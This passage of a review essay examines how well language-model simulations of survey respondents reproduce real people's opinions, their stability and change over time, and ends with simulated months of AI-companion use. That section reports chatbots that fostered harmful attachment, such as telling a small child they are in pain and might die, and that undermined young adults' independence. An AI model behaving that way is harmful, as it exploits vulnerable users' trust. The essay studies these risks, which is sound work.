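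A correction also applies only to the population and question it was estimated from. Wang's team used errors measured in one sample to adjust predictions for another. Because the team had no human answers from the second sample, it describes the result as agreement with the first. This problem is severe for forecasts of life with an AI companion, since nobody can yet answer a question about their tenth year with one. Researchers could measure the simulation's error after one year of use, but they would have to assume that the error stays the same for the next nine.

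## A simulated panel questioned twice

A simulation that runs for years needs respondents who stay recognizably the same people from one wave to the next. Researchers can check this over a few days by asking real and simulated respondents the same questions twice. In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) did this with US political surveys and also examined how each respondent's opinions on different issues fit together.

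Their main survey comes from the control group of an experiment on newspaper opinion pieces, reported in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018). The group's 622 members, recruited on Amazon's crowdwork site, answered 14 questions about climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes, and most answered again ten days later. The second survey is the 2024 General Social Survey, with 856 respondents. The third comes from the control group of an experiment on news coverage, reported in *Assessing the Breadth of Framing Effects* (Hopkins and Mummolo, 2017), in which 1,284 people rated federal spending in five areas.

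Each persona listed a real respondent's age, gender, race, education, party and ideology. Two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 26B, answered all three surveys. Bang and colleagues read the probability these models assigned to each option and drew one answer at random. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, which they ran in October 2026, answered only the ten-day survey.

### Too loyal to the party

The table gives each simulated value divided by the human value, so 1 is a perfect match. Two samples of real people differ by less than 10% on the first three measures and by up to 20% on the last. The ranges for Qwen and Gemma cover the three surveys.

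| | Qwen | Gemma | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between opinions on unrelated issues | 1.6–2.4 | 2.0–3.2 | 4.6 |
| Gap between Democrats and Republicans | 1.4–1.8 | 1.6–1.8 | 2.2 |
| SD within each party | 0.83–0.91 | 0.56–0.63 | 0.41 |
| Share of variance explained by party | 2.5–3.2 | 3.2–4.3 | 7.6 |

GPT-6.1-Sol, the newest and strongest model, differed most from people on every measure. Its ratios are consistent with each other if party explains about a tenth of the variance in people's answers to the ten-day survey and about three quarters of the variance in the model's. Suchecki and Florès found the same kind of over-determination with 31 facts, but here it is concentrated in party alone.

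Part of GPT's result may come from the procedure. GPT answered all 14 questions in one call, so it could make later answers consistent with earlier ones, whereas the open models' answers were separate draws. This difference could inflate the correlations between issues, but it less clearly explains the wide gap between the parties or the small spread within them.

Real voters' opinions are much less consistent across issues. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that most citizens form opinions issue by issue, and that consistent ideologies are largely confined to people who follow politics closely. The simulated public resembles a population made up of such people. Baldassarri and Gelman (2008), in *Partisans without Constraint*, found that between 1972 and 2004 Americans' views on issues became more closely tied to their party, but hardly more so to each other.

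### Why noise is the wrong kind of spread

Added randomness can widen the spread of simulated answers, but it lowers their test-retest reliability. For a simulated population, reliability on a question is

variance between personas / (variance between personas + variance within a persona),

where the first term is the variance of the personas' average answers, and the last is how much one persona's answer varies when the researcher repeats the question.

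Suppose people's answers to each of two questions have a variance of 4, of which 3 is stable, and the two answers correlate at 0.2. A simulation has a variance of only 2, half of it stable, and a correlation of 0.4. A researcher adds 2 units of random variance to each question. The total variance rises to 4, and the correlation falls to 0.2 because the noise in one answer is unrelated to the noise in the other. Both figures match the human ones, but reliability, the stable share of the variance, has dropped from 0.5 to 0.25, compared with 0.75 for people. Most of the differences between simulated people in the first wave will therefore be gone in the second.

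Something close to this happened with Qwen. Bang and colleagues tried higher temperatures, instructions to avoid stereotypes, and backstories, which are short first-person texts about the simulated person's life. They measured the error in the correlations between answers by adding up the squared differences from the human correlations over all pairs of questions and taking the square root. With 14 questions there are 91 pairs, so an error of 1.10 means a typical correlation is off by about 0.12. A second human sample also has an error of 1.10, because small samples differ by chance.

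The table shows results on the ten-day survey, after an adjustment that matches each party's answers to human totals. Reliability is shown relative to people's. The last column gives the error after Bang and colleagues forced each persona to answer consistently.

| Persona | Correlation error | Reliability | Error if forced to be consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic profile | 1.65 | 0.52 | 2.54 |
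| Basic profile, higher temperature | 1.48 | 0.34 | – |
| Instruction to vary answers | 1.52 | 0.44 | 2.24 |
| Backstory in the style of Argyle's team | 1.51 | 0.33 | 2.51 |
| Life story written by the model | 1.46 | 0.43 | 2.29 |

Even with the basic profile, Qwen was only about half as reliable as people. The remedies brought the correlations slightly closer to the human ones but made the personas even less reliable. When the personas had to be consistent, the improvement disappeared and the members of each party converged on that party's typical answers. The remedies had mostly added noise, which pulls every correlation toward zero and therefore looks like an improvement when the correlations start out too strong.

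The instruction to vary answers described real people as often holding mixed views that do not follow a party line. Before any adjustment, it weakened the correlations between unrelated issues by at most about 15% and moved the parties closer together, but it also reduced the spread within each party for every model on every survey. For GPT-6.1-Sol, that spread fell from 0.41 to 0.33 of the human SD. On the General Social Survey question about allowing an atheist to teach, every Gemma persona with this instruction gave the same answer.

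A more elaborate method, Anthology, generates life stories without any profile and then matches them to the population. On Qwen it reached a reliability of 0.59, the best of the existing methods, but its correlation error was 1.87. These results may understate how well the method works, because the original version samples its stories from base models, as *Anamnesis* (2026) explains, and Bang's team had only instruction-tuned versions.

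Raising the temperature often changes a model's answers very little. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, raised it from 0 to 1 for two models fine-tuned on answers to the World Values Survey. One model changed 3.7% of its answers and the other 7.1%, and the spread of their answers stayed at about half and two thirds of the human SD. *Focus particles and scalar inferences across humans and language models* (2026) tested how a model interprets sentences containing words such as "only" and found its answers highly stable at temperatures from 0 to 2. When a model gives nearly all its probability to one answer, sampling at a higher temperature still returns that answer.

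Where temperature does have an effect, raising it can make simulations less accurate. Lee and Wang (2026), in *Can Open-Weight Large Language Models (LLMs) Simulate Human Survey Populations?*, gave models a real person's answers to one psychological questionnaire and had them complete another. Raising the temperature moved the correlations between questionnaires further from the human ones. For Qwen3.8-27B, the average error grew from 0.23 to 0.31. The size of the effect is uncertain because the study used only 40 people for each of six pairs of questionnaires, but the direction was the same in all three models tested.

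### Opinions that change for no reason

In a study with two waves, low reliability looks like people changing their minds. Bang and colleagues counted how often a respondent's two answers fell on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. Real people switched sides on 8.1% of questions over ten days. With the existing methods, Qwen's simulated respondents switched on 14.9 to 18.1%, about twice as often.

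Some of the human switches may reflect real changes of opinion, but none of the simulated ones can, because nothing happened to the personas between the two answers. If a researcher had inserted an event between the waves, such as ten days with a new chatbot, they could easily have attributed changes to it that would have occurred anyway. Comparing the average answers of groups with and without the event would prevent this error, but a list of which individuals had changed would still be mostly noise.

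With every method except Anthology, by contrast, Gemma's simulated respondents switched sides less often than people did. GPT-6.1-Sol was also too consistent. People's answers correlated at roughly 0.65 to 0.75 across the ten days, and the model's basic personas were 1.38 times as reliable, so they gave almost exactly the same answers both times.

Models seem to be too consistent more often than too inconsistent. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models with people who had answered identically worded personality questions twice. People gave the same answer about 73% of the time. Seven of the models repeated themselves more often than that, with Gemma 4 31B at 99%, while Qwen3.8-27B did so 54% of the time. Most of the team works for a company, Artificial Societies, but the results agree well with Bang's. In both studies, the same Qwen model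 was unusually erratic and related Gemma models were unusually rigid.

A model can also repeat its answers without having a coherent personality. In that study, Llama 4 Scout gave the same answer 93% of the time, but when given pairs of opposite statements, it agreed with both or disagreed with both 21% of the time. People did this about 8% of the time.

### Giving each persona lasting opinions

Bang and colleagues propose a remedy that puts the variety into the persona so that it can persist until the next wave. Their method, Latent-Predisposition Personas, has four steps.

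The first step gives each simulated respondent hidden traits, which are drawn at random once and then kept. One trait is how closely they follow politics (25% very closely, 35% somewhat and 40% rarely). Another is how important they consider each of six values, such as tradition and personal success. The most important traits are deviations from the party line. For each issue, the software draws a number from a bell curve and turns it into a sentence saying that the respondent is somewhat or noticeably more liberal or conservative than most people who share their general politics, or about the same. Following Converse, the simulation makes these deviations depend on political interest. Respondents who follow politics very closely have none, those with moderate interest deviate on about half of the issues, and those with little interest deviate on about four fifths.

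One resulting persona is a strong Democrat who rarely follows politics. He is somewhat more conservative than his fellow liberals on climate change and noticeably more liberal on regulating banks. These sentences appear in the prompt every time he answers, so he should hold the same unusual views in both waves.

In the second step, the researchers read the model's probabilities for the answer options. The third step, sharpening, makes each persona more consistent by raising every probability to a power and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

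new pᵢ ∝ pᵢ^(1/τ), with τ = 0.15.

This is the same as lowering the temperature to 0.15. If a persona would choose between two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40%, sharpening changes them to about 94% and 6%, and the chance that two draws agree rises from 52% to 88%. Sharpening alone would make the simulated people answer like party stereotypes, as it did with the basic profiles, so the hidden traits have to make them differ from one another first.

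The last step calibrates the simulated answers to totals from a human survey, either for the whole population or for each party. If 30% of simulated respondents choose the highest rating and only 20% of people do, the method moves a third of the probability on that rating to the next one down. It does this for every persona, so those who gave higher answers than others still do. Calibrating by party necessarily removes the exaggerated gap between Democrats and Republicans, so a smaller gap after this step is not evidence that the model itself predicts the parties' answers better. Bang and colleagues took the totals from the half of each survey not used for testing, which favors the method more than using an older or different survey would. When they calibrated simulated answers to the 2024 General Social Survey with results from 2022, their method still had the lowest error among equally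 reliable methods.

### What improved, and why

On Qwen and the ten-day survey, reliability rose to 0.95 of the human level, and simulated respondents switched sides on 7.4% of questions, close to the human 8.1%. The correlation error was 1.68, no better than the basic profile's 1.65. The method's advantage is that it reaches near-human reliability without adding noise. When Bang and colleagues compared methods at 0.9 of human reliability, theirs had an error of 1.65, against 2.15 for the best alternative. Their method also had the lowest error at that reliability for both open models on all three surveys, although its lead was uncertain for Gemma on the spending survey. A second human sample would still do considerably better.

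The team chose the method's settings using Qwen on part of the ten-day survey, then kept them for the other surveys and for Gemma, changing only the names of the issues. The stability also held when they reworded the questions for the second wave. The method's reliability on Qwen was then 0.83 of the human level, compared with 0.32 to 0.44 for the alternatives.

Removing one ingredient at a time shows that the deviations from the party line matter most. Without them, the correlation error rose from 1.68 to 1.85 on Qwen and from 1.84 to 2.36 on Gemma. Replacing all the hidden traits with hobbies and daily routines raised it to 2.10 on Qwen, so the traits don't help merely by making the prompt longer. Including the values improved the results on Qwen and slightly worsened them on Gemma.

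Bang and colleagues also tried adding the deviations to the model's probabilities as numbers instead of describing them in the prompt. At 0.9 of human reliability, this worked nearly as well on Qwen (an error of 1.74 instead of 1.65) but not on Gemma (2.46 instead of 1.70). For Qwen, much of the benefit therefore comes from giving each persona any lasting deviation, and the model's understanding of the descriptions adds little.

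Because the software assigns the deviations at random, a researcher can't use them to tell which real Democrats have doubts about climate policy. The deviations make the simulated population more realistic, but they don't make its individual members more like the real people they represent. The method could still help a researcher estimate how many people hold a particular pair of views.

### Where the remedy falls short

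The researcher must know in advance which issues people disagree about. When Bang and colleagues described deviations on only three of the five issues in the ten-day survey, simulated opinions on the other two were still about 1.5 times as strongly correlated with the rest as real people's opinions were, the same as with basic profiles. Decades of surveys have identified the issues that divide people in politics, but nobody has a comparable list for a new kind of experience. All three tests used American political questions, where party is the main divide.

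The closed model, GPT-6.1-Sol, benefited less. OpenAI does not provide its answer probabilities, so sharpening was impossible, though the model hardly needed it. With calibration to overall totals, its correlation error was 2.47 with the hidden traits, compared with 3.91 for the best alternative. With calibration by party, simply instructing the model to vary its answers did better than the hidden traits, with an error of 1.91 compared with 2.22. The model applied each deviation to every question about an issue, so a persona described as conservative on climate gave conservative answers to every climate question. Opinions within the same issue became about twice as strongly correlated as they are among people.

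Simulated respondents also overreact to news. In Hopkins and Mummolo's experiment, people read items about crime, terrorism, health care or economic stimulus before rating federal spending. The effects were mostly limited to the issue in the news and closely related ones, and averaged only 0.10 SD on the issue itself. Qwen's basic personas moved by 0.64 SD on that issue and Gemma's by 0.45 SD. With the hidden traits, the shifts fell to 0.39–0.48 SD on Qwen and 0.31–0.38 SD on Gemma, still three to five times the human effect. Bang and colleagues fitted the calibration only to respondents who had seen no news item, so it could not have created these effects.

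A simulated panel can therefore give stable answers when nothing happens between rounds, yet change them too much after a single news story. Real people do sometimes change their views substantially. In the experiment by Coppock and colleagues, the opinion pieces shifted readers' views on the issue by 10 to 20 percentage points, and the shift lasted at least a month. A good simulation has to reproduce both the large response to a persuasive argument and the small response to a passing story, and a retest with nothing in between doesn't test either one.

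The remedy made Gemma's personas, which already changed their answers too little, even more rigid. With fixed traits and sharpening, they switched sides on 0.4% of questions, a twentieth of the human rate. Weaker sharpening would barely help, because Gemma's reliability was 1.18 times the human level even without sharpening. The hidden traits never change, and Bang and colleagues exclude genuine changes of opinion from the method. This matters little over ten days, but a persona that rarely follows politics and distrusts climate policy today will still do both in its tenth simulated year unless the researcher writes a change into the prompt.

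## Predicting people's answers years later

Panel studies survey the same people for years, so a researcher can give a model someone's early answers and compare its predictions with the person's later answers. This is the closest available test of whether a simulation can track real people through a long experience. Only some of the studies so far ask models to forecast later answers. Others test whether models respond to the date, or predict events such as marriages instead of opinions.

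### Forecasting answers eight years ahead

The Americans' Changing Lives survey questioned the same people in 1986, 1989, 1994, 2001, 2011 and 2019. In *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?*, Ziems, Held and colleagues (2026) gave models a person's answers from the earlier waves and asked them to predict that person's 2019 answer. They chose the questions by having GPT-4.1-mini identify the outcomes studied in 379 publications that use the survey.

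In the paper's example, a person talked on the phone with friends, neighbors or relatives two or three times a week in 1989 and 1994, and once a day in 2001 and 2011. The model has to fill in the 2019 answer. The prompt also contains the person's 2019 answer about attending religious services, so the task is somewhat easier than a true forecast.

The best model, Yi 1.5 34B, was right 65% of the time. Ziems and colleagues estimated that another five points would take more than 1,000 times as much computing power for training, and that accuracy would never exceed 77%. These estimates combine two fits:

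1. They measured the loss of 85 small models that shared an architecture and a body of training text, but used between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ arithmetic operations in training. The loss, a penalty for giving the correct answer a low probability, fell steadily as compute grew.
2. They compared loss with accuracy in 35 open models, most of them larger, and found a roughly straight line.

Yi had a loss of 0.9. On the straight line, the loss must fall by 0.36 for accuracy to rise by five points. If that takes more than 1,000 times the compute, each tenfold increase lowers the loss by less than 0.12.

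The ceiling appears to come from following the line until the loss reaches zero:

65 + 5 × (0.9 / 0.36) = 77.5.

But a model with zero loss would give every correct answer a probability of 100%, so its accuracy would be 100%. The line must therefore bend somewhere, and 77% is not the limit on how predictable people are. There is a limit, because people's answers are noisy and unpredictable things happen to them, but this calculation doesn't give its value.

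The thousandfold figure is also uncertain. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training Yi took about 7 × 10²³ operations, roughly 7,000 times as many as training the largest of the 85 small models. Ziems and colleagues advise treating their extrapolations as rough magnitudes. The thousandfold figure also assumes the same architecture and training text, but better methods or data could reach the same loss with less compute.

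They tested only base models, with at most 70 billion parameters, partly because later training narrows the range of answers. Their results therefore don't cover frontier reasoning models, or models that can search records and use tools. In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested three newer models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) on a Dutch panel. Given background facts and relevant answers from before 2023, the models matched a person's exact answers to a set of questions from 2023 51 to 54% of the time. That isn't directly comparable with Yi's 65%, because the questions differ and these models did not see earlier answers to the same questions, but it suggests that newer models still have difficulty predicting individuals.

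### What accuracy leaves out

An accuracy of 65% means little without a baseline, and Ziems and colleagues don't report how accurate a rule that repeats each person's 2011 answer would be. Over short periods, that rule is hard to beat. In *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation*, Lin, Yin and colleagues (2026) found that 68% to 85% of a panel of 1,034 US adults, depending on the question, gave the same answer four weeks later. The share should be lower after eight years, but without that baseline we can't tell whether Yi's forecasts are more accurate than repeating the 2011 answers.

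A rule can also score well on accuracy while getting change completely wrong. Suppose 70% of people give the same answer as in the last wave, 15% move up a point and 15% move down a point, and nothing in their records shows who will move.

| Rule | Accuracy | SD of predicted change |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat everyone's last answer | 70% | 0 |
| Draw each person's change from the true distribution | 53.5% | 0.55 |

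The real changes have an SD of 0.55. The less accurate rule reproduces that SD exactly, whereas the more accurate rule predicts that nobody changes. Similarly, a model without access to earlier answers can score well by giving everyone the most common answer, even though this removes all variation between people.

Jia's results show that accuracy can understate how much a simulation improves. GPT-5.4 matched people's answers 48% of the time without any personal information and 53% of the time with background facts, a profile and relevant earlier answers. With that information, the distance between the simulated and real distributions of answers fell from 0.530 to 0.306, where 0 is a perfect match. Accuracy was highest on questions where people mostly agreed and for people with common patterns of answers, and lowest for people with rare patterns. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level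 agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports that prompt changes that match more individual answers can make the overall distribution less accurate.

Ziems and colleagues were aware of the problem. When they tested opinions on the World Values Survey, they rejected accuracy because a model can do well by predicting only the dominant view. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead, which compares the real shares p with the predicted shares q:

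D = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ).

The divergence is 0 for a perfect match and grows quickly when a model assigns little probability to answers that many people choose. If people split 60–40 and the model predicts 90–10, the divergence is 0.31, using natural logarithms.

The models predicted the answers of narrow demographic groups in 17 countries and regions. The lowest average divergence was 0.23 in India and 0.48 in Myanmar. In Myanmar, each tenfold increase in compute lowered the divergence by about 0.25, so Ziems and colleagues estimate that it would approach zero with 83 times the compute (10^(0.48/0.25)). This estimate is far more optimistic than the forecast for the 2019 answers, and probably too optimistic, because it assumes that each tenfold increase removes a constant amount of error. Under the paper's general scaling formula, a power law, each tenfold increase removes a constant share of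 the remaining error, so the error never reaches zero.

Scores on standard benchmarks, which measure general ability, explained 60% of the differences in how well models simulated Canadians, but only 6% for Pakistanis. The link was stronger for places whose cities appeared more often in a sample of web text. Little text describes decades of life with an AI companion, so general ability may matter less for simulating people's answers about it, as it did for Pakistanis.

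Old survey results also compete strongly with models at predicting the answers of whole populations. *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?* (2026) rates a prediction by the number of real respondents it is worth. On 44 questions from weekly polls, the previous result was worth 286 respondents, while models that had not seen it were worth between 18 and 86. Of six models that did see it, only Claude Fable 5.2 improved on it significantly, reaching 390. Over several years, however, old results from the General Social Survey were worth only 75 respondents, and combining them with simulated answers raised this to between 85 and 171. Models may therefore add more to long forecasts than to short ones, at least for population shares.

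### Sixteen waves of a pandemic

The COVID-Dynamic study surveyed Americans 16 times between April 2020 and January 2021. Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, used it to test whether digital twins' answers reflect when a survey takes place. For each wave, they gave the twin a participant's demographics and answers to psychological scales and questionnaires about the pandemic and protests. The twin then answered other questions from the same wave, so it never had to predict later answers.

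Across all 16 waves, Zhang and Ma varied whether the prompt contained the date and a summary of the pandemic at that point, including its severity, unemployment and local restrictions. Neither addition consistently improved the answers. They then tested four models in more detail on the August 2020 wave. Some prompts moved the date into the past or future, or replaced COVID-19 with an invented "BEIGUO pandemic". For three of the models, accuracy varied by no more than half a percentage point. The fourth, gpt-oss-120b, did somewhat worse with the invented pandemic and with past dates. When asked, the models could usually identify the date and events in the prompt.

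Zhang and Ma conclude that the models register the date but give it little weight. That is plausible, but the date may also add nothing new, because the persona includes the participant's answers about the pandemic that week, which already reflect how it was affecting them. A stricter test would give the twin only the participant's April answers and have it predict January's. Zhang and Ma recommend testing models on periods after their training data ends, since a model trained on text about the whole pandemic has information that nobody had in August 2020.

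Zhang and Ma also tested whether the twins' answers erred toward the middle. For each task, they subtracted the person's answer from the twin's and fitted a line relating this error to the person's answer. The slopes were consistently negative, meaning twins tended to answer too low for people with high answers and too high for people with low ones.

A negative slope alone is weak evidence of compression, though. The slope equals

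r × k − 1,

where r is the correlation between the twins' and people's answers and k is the simulated SD divided by the human SD. It is −1 if every twin gives the same answer. But it is also −0.2 for real people who answer twice with a reliability of 0.8 and the same spread both times. Any imperfect prediction with a realistic spread has a negative slope. The stronger evidence is Zhang and Ma's direct comparison of spreads, which found that the twins' answers varied substantially less than people's.

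### Predicting events instead of judgments

The German Socio-Economic Panel has followed households since 1984. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) turned the records of 65,606 participants into dated lists of events, such as finishing school, changing jobs, marrying or receiving a diagnosis. They fine-tuned Mistral Small 3.1, an open model with 24 billion parameters, on 80% of these people and tested it on the rest.

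In the main test, each model predicts the next event in a person's life and the person's age when it happens. The table compares the fine-tuned model, also called LifeSentence, with XGBoost, a statistical method based on decision trees that was the strongest alternative on these measures.

| | LifeSentence | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct type of event | 61.6% | 58.2% |
| Correct type and age | 35.3% | 15.0% |
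| Average error in age when the type is correct | 1.15 years | 1.78 years |

Most of the gain is in timing. The abstract describes a threefold improvement in predicting the event and its timing together, but these figures show an improvement of about 2.4 times. Some events are also predictable because of how the researchers defined them. For example, they assigned retirement at 67 to everyone without an earlier retirement record.

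LifeSentence can also generate the rest of a recorded life, a period that averaged 23 years. Of all the event types that appeared in either the real or the predicted future, about 63% appeared in both. Turning the predicted sequence into the real one took about eight changes, compared with 20 or more for the neural networks that Liu's team trained from scratch. The predicted ages at childbirth, marriage and death were spread much like the real ones, and the predicted sequences were more varied than those from the other methods.

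This variety comes entirely from differences in people's recorded histories. The model ran at temperature zero, so two people with identical records would get identical predicted futures. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model produces a single future without a reliable estimate of its uncertainty, and they consider such an estimate essential before anyone uses the model for individuals.

A list of events also leaves out how people judge them. Two people can divorce at the same age, and one may remember it as a disaster and the other as a relief. One of the study's 18 tasks does involve judgments. The model estimates yearly income, life satisfaction and health satisfaction from the events of a whole life. But those include events from after the year in question, so the model is reconstructing the past. Liu and colleagues describe average results, such as a drop in satisfaction after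 a diagnosis. The panel asks about life satisfaction every year, so researchers could use the same data to test real forecasts of it.

### Measuring change itself

A study that predicts how people's answers change over time should report how widely its predicted changes vary. The simplest measure is the standard deviation of the predicted changes between two survey waves divided by the standard deviation of the real changes. The study should also report its errors for the people whose real changes were furthest from the average, such as the 10% whose satisfaction fell most.

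The observed change in a person's opinion includes the noise in both of their answers. If settled opinions change with a variance of 4 and each answer adds a noise variance of 1, the observed changes have a variance of 6. A simulation that reproduced every settled change perfectly, but none of the noise, would have an SD only about 0.82 times the observed one. Point forecasts should vary even less, so researchers must say whether they are reporting point forecasts or draws from a predicted distribution.

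Even the best possible forecaster will make large errors on extreme cases, because these people were selected for having something unexpected happen to them. A fair test compares the simulation's errors with those of a statistical model on the same people. It also counts how many simulated people changed as much as the extreme cases did, whether or not they were the same people.

Ziems and colleagues report neither the spread of change nor the errors for people who changed most. Zhang and Ma report the spread of answers and the slope of the errors within waves, but nothing about change between waves. Liu's team reports the spread of ages at which events happen, which is useful for events but doesn't show how widely changes in satisfaction vary.

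Lin and colleagues come closer, but over a much shorter period. They questioned their US panel about the economy in September, October and November 2026, after the model's training data ended. Each simulated person started with a real participant's September answers and then received economic news. The model classified the news as making the outlook better or worse for that person, and a fixed rule set the chance that an answer would change. The researchers tuned that rule to past movements in a national index, so the amount of change did not come from the language model alone.

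The simulation predicted changes in the gaps between groups well. Across 14 comparisons, such as stockholders against people without stocks, predicted and real changes correlated at 0.93. The simulation exaggerated the largest change, predicting that Democrats would gain 18.3 points on Republicans when they actually gained 11.2.

The model barely predicted which individuals would change. After accounting for people's starting points, predicted and real changes correlated at 0.089, so the predictions explained less than 1% of the variance. The model's typical error was 27.7 points on an index about 148 points wide, compared with 29.1 for assuming that nobody changed and 25.1 for a simple rule that moved people toward the average. That rule had an advantage because it was fitted to other participants' real changes.

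When Lin and colleagues added traits such as optimism and financial satisfaction to the personas, the simulation's correlation fell from 0.089 to 0.040. Adding similar information to a regression fitted to the real changes raised its correlation from 0.034 to 0.168, so the traits contained a useful signal that the language model did not use.

Only about half of the 1,999 people who answered in September were still in the panel eight weeks later. Over years, dropout can remove from the data the people whose answers are most important to predict correctly. If those whose lives change most are also the most likely to leave, even a study that reports every measure above will underestimate its forecast errors for them.

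## Simulated months with an AI companion, and what human studies found

AI companions are too new for decades-long panels, so the human evidence consists of experiments lasting about a month, one year-long study and surveys of current users. Simulations can also cover a month, so it should be possible to check them against the human experiments. But so far they have measured different things. The simulation described first scores how well the chatbot behaves, while the human studies measure how people feel.

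### A month in six steps a day

In *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated users who talked to chatbots every day for 30 days. They divided the users into four age groups (3–6, 7–13, 14–18 and 19–29) and defined six risks for each group. One risk for the youngest was believing that the chatbot is alive, and one for the oldest was letting it make their decisions. Each risk had three characters, one each with high, moderate and low psychological vulnerability. Each character had a background, beliefs, a way of speaking and a typical way of forming attachments. The chatbot played a role suited to the age group, such as a study tutor for schoolchildren or a confidante called "Sister Lucy" for teenagers.

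A set of numbers between 0 and 1 describes the character's state of mind. For the risk of believing that the chatbot is alive, they include separation anxiety and craving for attachment. Each simulated day then runs as follows:

1. A language model writes three possible scenes, based on a library of ordinary events and events meant to bring out the risk.
2. A partly random rule selects one of the scenes.
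3. A model turns the character's numbers into an inner monologue.
4. Another model reads the monologue and plays the character, talking to the chatbot for up to seven turns.
5. A model summarizes the conversation, and the software adds the three most relevant summaries from earlier days to the next day's prompts.
6. A "director" model reads the conversation and changes each number by at most 0.2.

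Shen's team added the limit in the last step to prevent implausibly sudden changes, but it still allows a child to go from no separation anxiety to the maximum in five days. The paper includes no human data on how fast such feelings change.

The rule for selecting a scene works like a race. Each scene gathers points at a certain speed, with some noise, and the first to reach a threshold wins. Half of the time, the speed is

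v = 0.5 + 1.5 × (e − r),

where e is how strongly the scene appeals to the character and r is how strongly caution holds the character back. The other half of the time, the speed is a random number between 0.1 and 1.5.

This design has one advantage over drawing a new random answer in every wave. Because the numbers carry over, a chance event on day 3 can still affect a character on day 20, so two copies of the same character could diverge and stay different. But how far they diverge depends on the designers' settings, and nobody has fitted those settings to differences between real people.

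### What the scores show

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rated the chatbot's behavior each day from 0 to 4. A chatbot that tells a small child it is in pain and might die gets 0, and one that kindly explains why a program can't feel pain gets 4. After a day with a score of 0 or 1, the model looked for earlier replies that had led to the problem and took a point off the score for each of those days.

The study tested six chatbots on 24 risks with three characters per risk, for a total of 432 trials and 12,960 simulated days. Young adults received the least safe treatment, with an average score of 2.64, followed by the youngest children at 2.91. The two groups in between both averaged about 3.17. The lowest scores of all were for supporting young adults' independence (1.92) and encouraging their ties with other people (2.06). GPT-5 scored highest overall and DeepSeek-V3 lowest.

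The age pattern may instead reflect which model played the users. Experts helped the team choose the most convincing actor model for each age group. GPT-4o played the youngest and the oldest users, the two groups with the lowest scores. Qwen-Max played the schoolchildren, and Llama 4 Maverick played the teenagers. The risks and the chatbots' roles also differed between ages, so the study can't separate the effect of age from the effect of the actor model.

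Some chatbots behaved worse toward moderately vulnerable characters than toward highly vulnerable ones. All six did so when the risk was excessive intimacy with a teenager. Shen and colleagues suggest that open distress triggers a chatbot's safeguards, while gradual testing of boundaries does not. That is plausible, but the intimacy result depends on a single moderately vulnerable teenage character.

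### Does safety wear off?

The paper's main claim is that short tests make companions look safer than they are. Shen's team measured the share of trials whose running average score was at least as high as their first-day score. By day 30, this share had fallen to between 37.5% and 55.6%, depending on the chatbot. It hardly fell after day 20, so they recommend testing for at least 20 days, or 140 turns.

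The trouble is that this share falls even if the chatbot never gets worse. Suppose a chatbot scores 4 on a share p of days and 2 on the others, entirely at random. A trial that starts with a 2 can never fall below its starting score. A trial that starts with a 4 falls below it at the first bad day and can't recover. The share still at or above the starting score on day t is therefore

1 − p + pᵗ.

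| | Day 5 | Day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Safer chatbot (4 on 90% of days) | 69% | 14% |
| Less safe chatbot (4 on 60% of days) | 48% | 40% |

The safer chatbot's curve declines more slowly and ends lower, although neither chatbot changes. Shen's team found a similar pattern among its characters. Those with low vulnerability received the safest replies, and their curve fell most gradually but ended lowest. The team interprets this as delayed risk for users who seem safe, but ordinary day-to-day variation could produce it. Each day's average score would be better evidence of whether the chatbots deteriorated.

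### One run of each character

In the study's one check against human judgment, three experts in psychology, education and AI safety scored 100 of the conversations without seeing the judge's scores. Agreement between the judge and the experts' consensus was 0.79 on weighted kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 can apply the scoring rules, but no evidence that a real 15-year-old would have said what the simulated one said. Shen's team does not claim that its characters represent a population, and describes them as instruments for probing particular risks.

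The design also rules out any estimate of within-group variance. Each combination of chatbot, risk and character ran once, so there is only one simulated month for, say, a lonely young adult using GPT-5. If that month went badly, nobody can tell whether most such months would. Repeating each combination 50 times would answer this for simulated users, since the system's random choices can make each run different. The resulting spread would still need to be compared with the spread among real people.

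The score describes the chatbot's behavior, which is a more basic limitation for anyone forecasting how users will judge the month. A user could be glad of the month even if the chatbot behaved badly, or regret it even if the chatbot behaved impeccably.

### Small average effects on real users

Three randomized trials have followed real users for three or four weeks. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) ran the largest, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of the model Llama 3.1 70B, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They made these versions by adding different amounts of a steering vector, a learned pattern that shifts the model's internal activity. Users find a steering vector harder to override than an instruction in the prompt.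 Participants talked to the chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday, about either their emotional lives or British politics.

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. Participants used text or voice and discussed personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) compared using the companion app Replika with playing word games for ten minutes a day.

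| | People and length | Comparison | Average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 for 4 weeks | Warm and cold chatbots | Emotional health 0.00 SD, social health +0.04 SD, neither significant |
| Fang and colleagues | 981 for 4 weeks | Text and voice, three kinds of topic | Loneliness slightly lower at the end (coefficient −0.02) |
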